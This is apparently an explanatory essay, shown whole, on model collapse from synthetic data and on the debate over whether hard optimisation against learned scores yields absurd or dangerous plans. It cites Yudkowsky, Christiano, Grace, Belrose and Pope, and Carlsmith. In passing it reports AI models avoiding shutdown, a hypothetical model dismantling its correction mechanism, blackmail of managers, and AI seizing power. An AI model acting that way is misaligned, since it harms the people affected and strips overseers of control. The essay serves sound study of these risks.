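Dohmatob and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that adding data eventually stops helping. In this example, the model with 1% synthetic data still becomes a hundred times more accurate as its dataset grows, and its output never becomes meaningless. They also count as synthetic any data from a distribution that differs from the test distribution, so badly labelled human data would have the same effect. The floor depends on c², so it falls if better models produce better synthetic data.

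In experiments with small networks and handwritten digits, the error leveled off. When the researchers mixed generated stories into GPT-2's training data, even moderate amounts slowed its improvement. They expected its error to level off eventually, but the experiment didn't reach that point.

### One process, several verdicts

These papers disagree partly about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, including runaway error, any increase in error, loss of variety, loss of rare cases and the appearance of things that never occurred in the real data. In one case, two groups looked at the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

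The regression with accumulating data shows how much the definitions can differ. After 100 generations, its error is 1.635 times the first model's. If all the accumulated data had been real, the error would have fallen to about 0.01 times the first model's.

| Definition of collapse | Did the accumulating model collapse? |
|---|---|
| Error grows without limit (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in their theory) | No |
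| Any increase over training on the real data alone | Yes |
| More data stops reducing the error (Dohmatob and colleagues) | Yes |
| Error far above that from the same amount of real data (Wu and colleagues) | Yes, about 160 times |

So "accumulation avoids collapse" and "mixing in synthetic data doesn't prevent collapse" can both be true of the same series of models. None of these four definitions requires the output to be nonsense.

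The definitions don't explain every disagreement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a small image model deteriorated quickly even with accumulated data, and they don't know why their own result differed.

### How this compares with current training

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that new synthetic text is added to the older text online, and that Meta trained successive Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. This is much closer to accumulating data than to replacing it, although the human-written share is falling and nobody knows where it will settle.

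Developers also use synthetic data on purpose. Marchi and colleagues call this routine for language models, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe that uses only synthetic data. The closed loop in the proofs requires many generations of training on model output, not just one. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for example, studies a single round of training on mixtures of web text, rephrased text and generated textbooks. Yi and colleagues say that developers rarely use unfiltered synthetic data.

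The experiments described here use small models or simple statistical ones, usually in loops that the researchers set up to cause collapse. None shows a deployed model collapsing. *Dream machine* (2026), a commentary on the creative industries, calls the evidence from recent releases mixed and notes that most companies haven't disclosed how much synthetic text they filter out. Without that information, it would be hard to trace a decline in a released model to training on synthetic text.

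Schaeffer and colleagues predict that accumulating synthetic data won't cause a catastrophic rise in error, but that models will lose some rare cases. The researchers don't know how many or how quickly. The loss could easily go unnoticed in average test scores, because rare cases contribute so little to them. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

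## The argument that strong optimisation ends in nonsense

The experiments on model collapse and over-optimisation tested existing systems, most of them small. The best-known general argument for a drift into nonsense concerns future systems that search much harder for whatever scores well. Yudkowsky made it in the 2018 comment where he predicted "weird squiggles" in learned functions. He was objecting to Christiano's plan to train a well-behaved model by gradient descent and then use models like it to help train more capable ones.

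Yudkowsky accepted that gradient descent could eventually produce human-level thinking. But he expected a network trained on a loss to minimise only some of it, leaving squiggles around ordinary-looking inputs. A system that makes plans would then run into them, because any plan that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random one. The argument has roughly four premises:

1. The training data don't settle what a learned function does on inputs unlike them.
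2. A powerful search reaches such inputs.
3. The search selects those that the learned function scores far higher than people would.
4. More computing power doesn't remove these errors.

If all four hold, whatever the search selects may look absurd to people. In his comment, Yudkowsky draws only the weaker conclusion that the squiggles will break the behaviour people hoped for.

Experiments on today's networks can test whether learned functions go wrong away from their training data, how large the errors are and whether more computing power fixes them. But how people build future systems will determine how widely those systems search and whether they keep only the highest-scoring result. Even if a system had all the squiggles Yudkowsky predicted, it could rarely encounter them if it doesn't maximise anything.

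For example, suppose a network scores plans correctly, except that one plan in a million is worthless and gets the highest possible score. A search that looks at random plans and keeps the best-scoring one does worse the longer it runs:

| Plans considered | Chance of picking a worthless plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The network is equally accurate in every row. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay by the programmer Zack Davis, also argues that a function that is almost always right on natural inputs isn't safe for guiding an enormous search.

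However, maximising a learned score isn't harmful by itself. Suppose the learned score is within 1 point of the intended score for every plan. It can then overrate the chosen plan by at most 1 point and underrate the best plan by at most 1 point, so the chosen plan is at most 2 points worse than the best, however hard the system searches. But ordinary training lowers the average error without limiting the largest one. Much of the dispute is about how large the rare errors are and whether anything can limit them.

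### Counting the functions that fit

Data from a limited range doesn't determine how a function continues beyond it, but this alone doesn't make a bad continuation likely. According to the counting argument, training will probably find a function that continues badly, because many functions fit the training data and only a few of them behave as intended elsewhere.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise this reasoning as applied to scheming, where an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. They argue that the same reasoning would rule out things networks do all the time, such as learning to add. Two numbers below 10,000 can form 100 million ordered pairs, with 19,999 possible sums. In one experiment, the training set contained only 992 of these problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right has more than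 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions give random answers to the other problems. If training picked one of them at random, it would get about one unseen problem in 20,000 right. But networks trained on this task generalise to unseen problems.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so an inability to represent them can't explain why ordinary training avoids them. They added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on held-out data. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but less than 53% accurate on a test where guessing would get 50%. Networks trained the ordinary way got 98.5%. The bad solutions often had weights similar to those of the good one, yet ordinary gradient descent didn't end up at them.

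Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possibilities is informative only if each is equally likely. Dice land on each face equally often because people make them that way. Davis explains why gradient descent does better than chance. Many different settings of the weights compute the same simple function, so simple functions take up large regions of weight space, and gradient descent is more likely to end up in one of those regions.

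Defenders of the counting argument reply that they can weight each function by how likely training is to find it, and that most of the likely functions still don't generalise as people want. Davis objects that this argument would also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and chatbots that follow instructions in languages missing from their instruction training. A sound version of the argument has to explain why those systems work and a future one won't.

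The simplest function that fits may also be the wrong one. The CoinRun agent learned to move right, which is at least as simple as looking for coins. But placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels largely fixed this. Countless bizarre rules would have fitted the new levels too, and the agent doesn't seem to have learned any of them.

CoinRun is weaker evidence about more capable systems. An agent that understood it was in training could behave well whatever its goal was, so we couldn't infer its goal from that behaviour. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces agents with a separate goal of this kind. They think behaviour comes first and a goal is a way of describing patterns in it.

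The preference for simple functions is good evidence that networks don't behave arbitrarily away from their data, but it doesn't rule out squiggles. The network that separated two spheres made no errors on 20 million random points, yet a search still found points it misclassified. The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form: a learned function is usually sensible on new inputs and occasionally badly wrong.

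### The dispute about faces

Yudkowsky had argued earlier that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component could ruin the result. A powerful system whose goals left out boredom, for example, might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answers that faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave it off. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person listing human values might forget boredom, but a network that learns from examples tends to make smaller errors. Grace argues that these smaller errors are the relevant ones, and does not know of any slight change to human values that would be catastrophic.

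Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, replied that this would be reassuring only if the "maximally facelike" image looked human. People disagreed about what that image would be. Grace's faces came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into pictures and a discriminator learns to tell those pictures from photographs. One commenter set all the random numbers to zero, their most probable value, and got an ordinary face. But that face is the most probable image only in terms of the generator's input numbers. Searching for the image that the discriminator scored highest would probably produce something much stranger.

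Grace's defenders replied that nobody makes faces that way. A generator samples typical faces and doesn't maximise anything, and further training makes its pictures more realistic. Soares's defenders agreed but said this was why the comparison failed. An AI can produce typical essays from a model of what essays are like, but to find the best possible essay it needs a score that stays accurate under a hard search. If people want it to find unusually good plans, it needs that kind of score too.

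A planner could combine the two by sampling realistic plans and using a score to steer among them. One of Grace's defenders argued that a request for a happy person might then produce a realistic picture of a corpse rather than a distorted face. That would be coherent misgeneralisation, which could be more dangerous than nonsense because an unrealistic plan wouldn't work.

The forecaster Ege Erdil replied that a planner restricted to what people would do can't find plans that people wouldn't think of. Letting it search further brings back the original problem. The restriction also isn't a complete safeguard, since a person might build a dangerous maximiser.

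Belrose and Pope describe a hypothetical hospital planner whose search does end in nonsense. The planner asks a language model for N possible plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If N is very large, they expect it to pick something like telling the staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery, because the classifier learned from past medical plans, and mentions of cleaning and checking would lower its estimate more than blackmail would.

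This is a thought experiment, and it supports the second and third premises even though its authors are arguing against AI doom. They agree with Yudkowsky that a hard search against a learned score can select absurd plans, but disagree with him about the danger, because an absurd plan is often useless. A hard search doesn't always produce absurd results. A search against a robust image classifier produced recognisable animals, so the result depends on which features the network has learned.

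### Rare errors and judging plans

Erdil discussed Grace's article with Ronny Fernandez, who thought its sections on values were the strongest part. Erdil was less worried about AI than Grace was, but found the argument from the faces unconvincing. The generator did well at the task it was trained on, but Erdil asked whether anyone would trust its understanding of faces enough to connect it to an arbitrarily powerful optimiser.

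Erdil guessed that one or two in a million of the generated faces would look very unrealistic. This hardly matters for pictures, because someone can throw the bad one away and retrain the model. But if one decision in a million costs $10 billion, the average cost is $10,000 per decision. A low error rate is therefore reassuring only when the damage from a single error is also limited.

Fernandez suggested another difference, which Erdil agreed was important. People can tell almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, but they can't reliably tell whether a plan is good. For example, a thief might replace a diamond with a copy that looks the same on camera. Training on people's judgements would then reward plans that look good, and the errors would stay in the training data because nobody would notice them.

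They also disagreed about what a "small" difference in values means. Grace treats it as a distance that shrinks with more data. Erdil doubted that one number could capture it. Fernandez proposed comparing the best possible world by your values with the best possible world by the AI's, and measuring how much worse the second is by your values. Both thought this distance would be large even between the two of them. The measure compares worlds fully optimised for one person's or AI's values, so it can be large even when two people would make nearly the same choices in daily life.

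### Does the system have to be a maximiser?

Grace questions that assumption. Calculating the best possible action in every situation is computationally intractable, so every real system only approximates a maximiser. Grace describes a range of systems, from a thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to one that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. A household robot made of a huge number of "if this, then that" rules could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do it.

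Commercial incentives could favour either strong maximisers or weaker ones. A system that finds its own strategies saves its owner work, but if strong maximisers produce bad results whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to prefer systems that optimise less strongly. Soares answered that narrow systems can exist but won't matter, presumably because more powerful ones will determine what happens. Neither prediction follows from how gradient descent works, so the second premise remains partly a forecast about what people will build.

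Christiano also questioned the argument, because developers can train a model on the strange inputs that its own search produces, and keep doing so as those inputs change. He thought the evidence so far suggested a limit on the total errors a network would make during this process. He agreed that there was no reason to expect good performance if developers trained the model only on ordinary inputs and then searched for strange ones.

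The difficulty is that some mistakes prevent their own correction. Christiano's example was a model that mistakenly dismantles the mechanism meant to correct it. He hoped to train models to stay well clear of anything irreversible, even if they often made smaller mistakes.

Another researcher objected that an AI doing something as large as preventing a nuclear war can't treat catastrophe as a separate part of the task. Dividing the work into small decisions and taking votes helps only if the mistakes are independent. If 11 copies of a model are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time when their mistakes are independent, and 10% of the time when they are all wrong on the same questions. Copies of one network have the same squiggles, so their mistakes would probably be closer to the second case.

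### Can more computing power remove the errors?

On the fourth premise, Christiano's best guess was that a network needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to classify every slightly altered picture correctly than to classify most pictures correctly. He expected adversarial training to work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. He compared the problem to cryptography, where a working program can stay secure as computers get faster if its users choose longer keys. He put the chance that AI alignment is a problem of this kind at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky put it below one in ten.

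Yudkowsky and Christiano also drew opposite lessons from GANs. Yudkowsky wrote that if Christiano were right, GANs would have pretty much worked the first time anyone tried them. Christiano answered that they had, and Ian Goodfellow, who invented GANs, says they worked on the night he thought of them. GANs were also unstable to train, though Christiano considered this unsurprising. In any case, one invention is weak evidence about a whole field.

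Davis reviewed the question in 2024 and leaned toward Christiano, while disclaiming expertise. One reason was that an image that fools one network often fools others. Different networks should have different flaws if adversarial examples were just like the bugs in a hastily written program. Davis was also impressed by the attacks Mądry and colleagues made on their robust digit classifier. These deleted part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or the left side of an 8 to make a 3, rather than adding what looked like random specks, although some meaningless marks remained. Together with the altered photographs that changed people's answers, this suggested to Davis that better methods, perhaps using more computing power, could remove the squiggles.

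A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* added that scale might already have reduced one difference between neural networks and people. When an object's shape and texture suggest different labels, people go by shape 96% of the time. ViT-22B, a very large image model, did so 87% of the time, much more often than earlier networks. Another commenter pointed out that researchers had been trying to fix networks' bias towards texture while also making models larger, so size may not be the cause.

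Yudkowsky's prediction in 2018 was narrower than the fourth premise. He expected that by the time people were trying to build human-level AI with machine learning, every competitive form of supervised learning then available would still have squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. The earlier published results are consistent with this, because robust networks still make many errors under attack and are less accurate on ordinary pictures. But accuracy under attack has risen a great deal since 2017, partly through more data and computing power, as Christiano expected. The word "competitive" matters because developers may not use a robust network if a fragile one does better on ordinary work.

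Another objection to Davis is that adversarial training needs labels, which are harder to get for plans than for pictures. A slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog, so the program can reuse the original label. A search for plans can reach situations that resemble nothing anyone has labelled. Asking people to label each one would be slow and expensive, and some situations might fool them too. Adversarial training also requires a description of what the attacker may do, which is hard to write when the attacker is a superintelligent planner that can change almost anything. More computing power doesn't supply the missing labels, so Christiano could be right about pictures but wrong about plans.

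### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its main claim, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding.

The restatement emphasises what an AI is driven to do more than errors in a learned function. To explain why an AI's aims may differ from what it was trained to do, the book's online supplement gives the example of a hypothetical AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, and any of these preferences would lead it to paint the barn. A smarter AI with more options could satisfy the same preferences in ways that have nothing to do with barns.

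*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from the supplement, compares this to human taste. Sweetness was a good sign of nutrition for our ancestors, and evolution made us like it. After people invented junk food, the tastiest foods available were unhealthy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described this as a small difference in the training environment that became a big one after a technological upgrade.

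This is a different kind of nonsense from the endlessly cleaned operating room. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to pursue its aims very competently, even though those aims would seem pointless to people. In the terms used for CoinRun, that is coherent misgeneralisation, and a system whose plans became gibberish would be much less of a threat.

The supplement's *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists odd and harmful behaviour as evidence that current models have strange drives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. ChatGPT encouraged some users' delusions, although it could explain in other conversations why doing so was harmful. These cases show that models can behave in ways their developers didn't intend. But Yudkowsky and Soares chose the cases because they were strange, so they are poor evidence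 of how often such behaviour occurs or whether it gets worse as models improve.

Critics also object to the comparison with evolution. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* calls the book's case more of an extended metaphor than an argument and says it offers no theory that data could refute. Christiano had earlier suggested animal breeding as a better comparison, because developers can choose what to select for and keep correcting the result. He argued that people who carefully bred animals for friendliness would probably get friendly ones. A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares replied that breeders also got pugs that struggle to breathe, because selection for one trait can change others that nobody is watching. Each comparison makes its conclusion plausible without measuring what gradient descent does.

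### Good enough on the inputs that matter

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* in reply to the book, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He grants much of the book's argument, including that AIs may well have strange motivations and that extreme optimisation of long-term goals that aren't exactly right would produce a world of almost no value to people. But he concludes only that nobody should build an AI to optimise such goals without limit.

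Carlsmith would rather aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such a refusal applies to an action, not to its long-term results, so an agent that refuses to lie in this way won't tell one lie today to avoid telling five later. Its idea of lying has to be good enough in the dangerous situations the agent actually meets, but it doesn't have to match ours in every imaginable case. Similarly, a classifier can be useful for sorting cat pictures even though an attacker could fool it.

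On this view, the first and fourth premises could both be true without leading to disaster. Squiggles would remain, but developers could limit which ones the system reached by restricting what it could do. Carlsmith points out that current models behave fairly well on many inputs unlike their training data, and that people who count the strange failures as evidence should count these successes too. He has not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal. So far, models that misbehave have mostly pursued goals that people can recognise, such as completing a task or avoiding shutdown.

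Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour today is a balance between many drives, and that the balance will shift as an AI becomes smarter and gains more control over its surroundings. Carlsmith agrees that developers can't easily check in advance how a system will behave at its first real opportunity to take power, and that strange motivations make its behaviour harder to predict. He is mainly hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research before anyone builds much stronger ones. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have alien drives.

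Carlsmith also concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results. Suppose someone tells an AI to make as much money as possible without breaking the law. The AI's idea of breaking the law is a learned function, and a hard search for profit will favour illegal plans that this function fails to recognise as illegal. Refusing certain actions therefore doesn't remove the problem in the third premise. Refusal helps if it also covers most of the plans near the legal boundary and the AI has few opportunities to do serious harm with the ones it misses.
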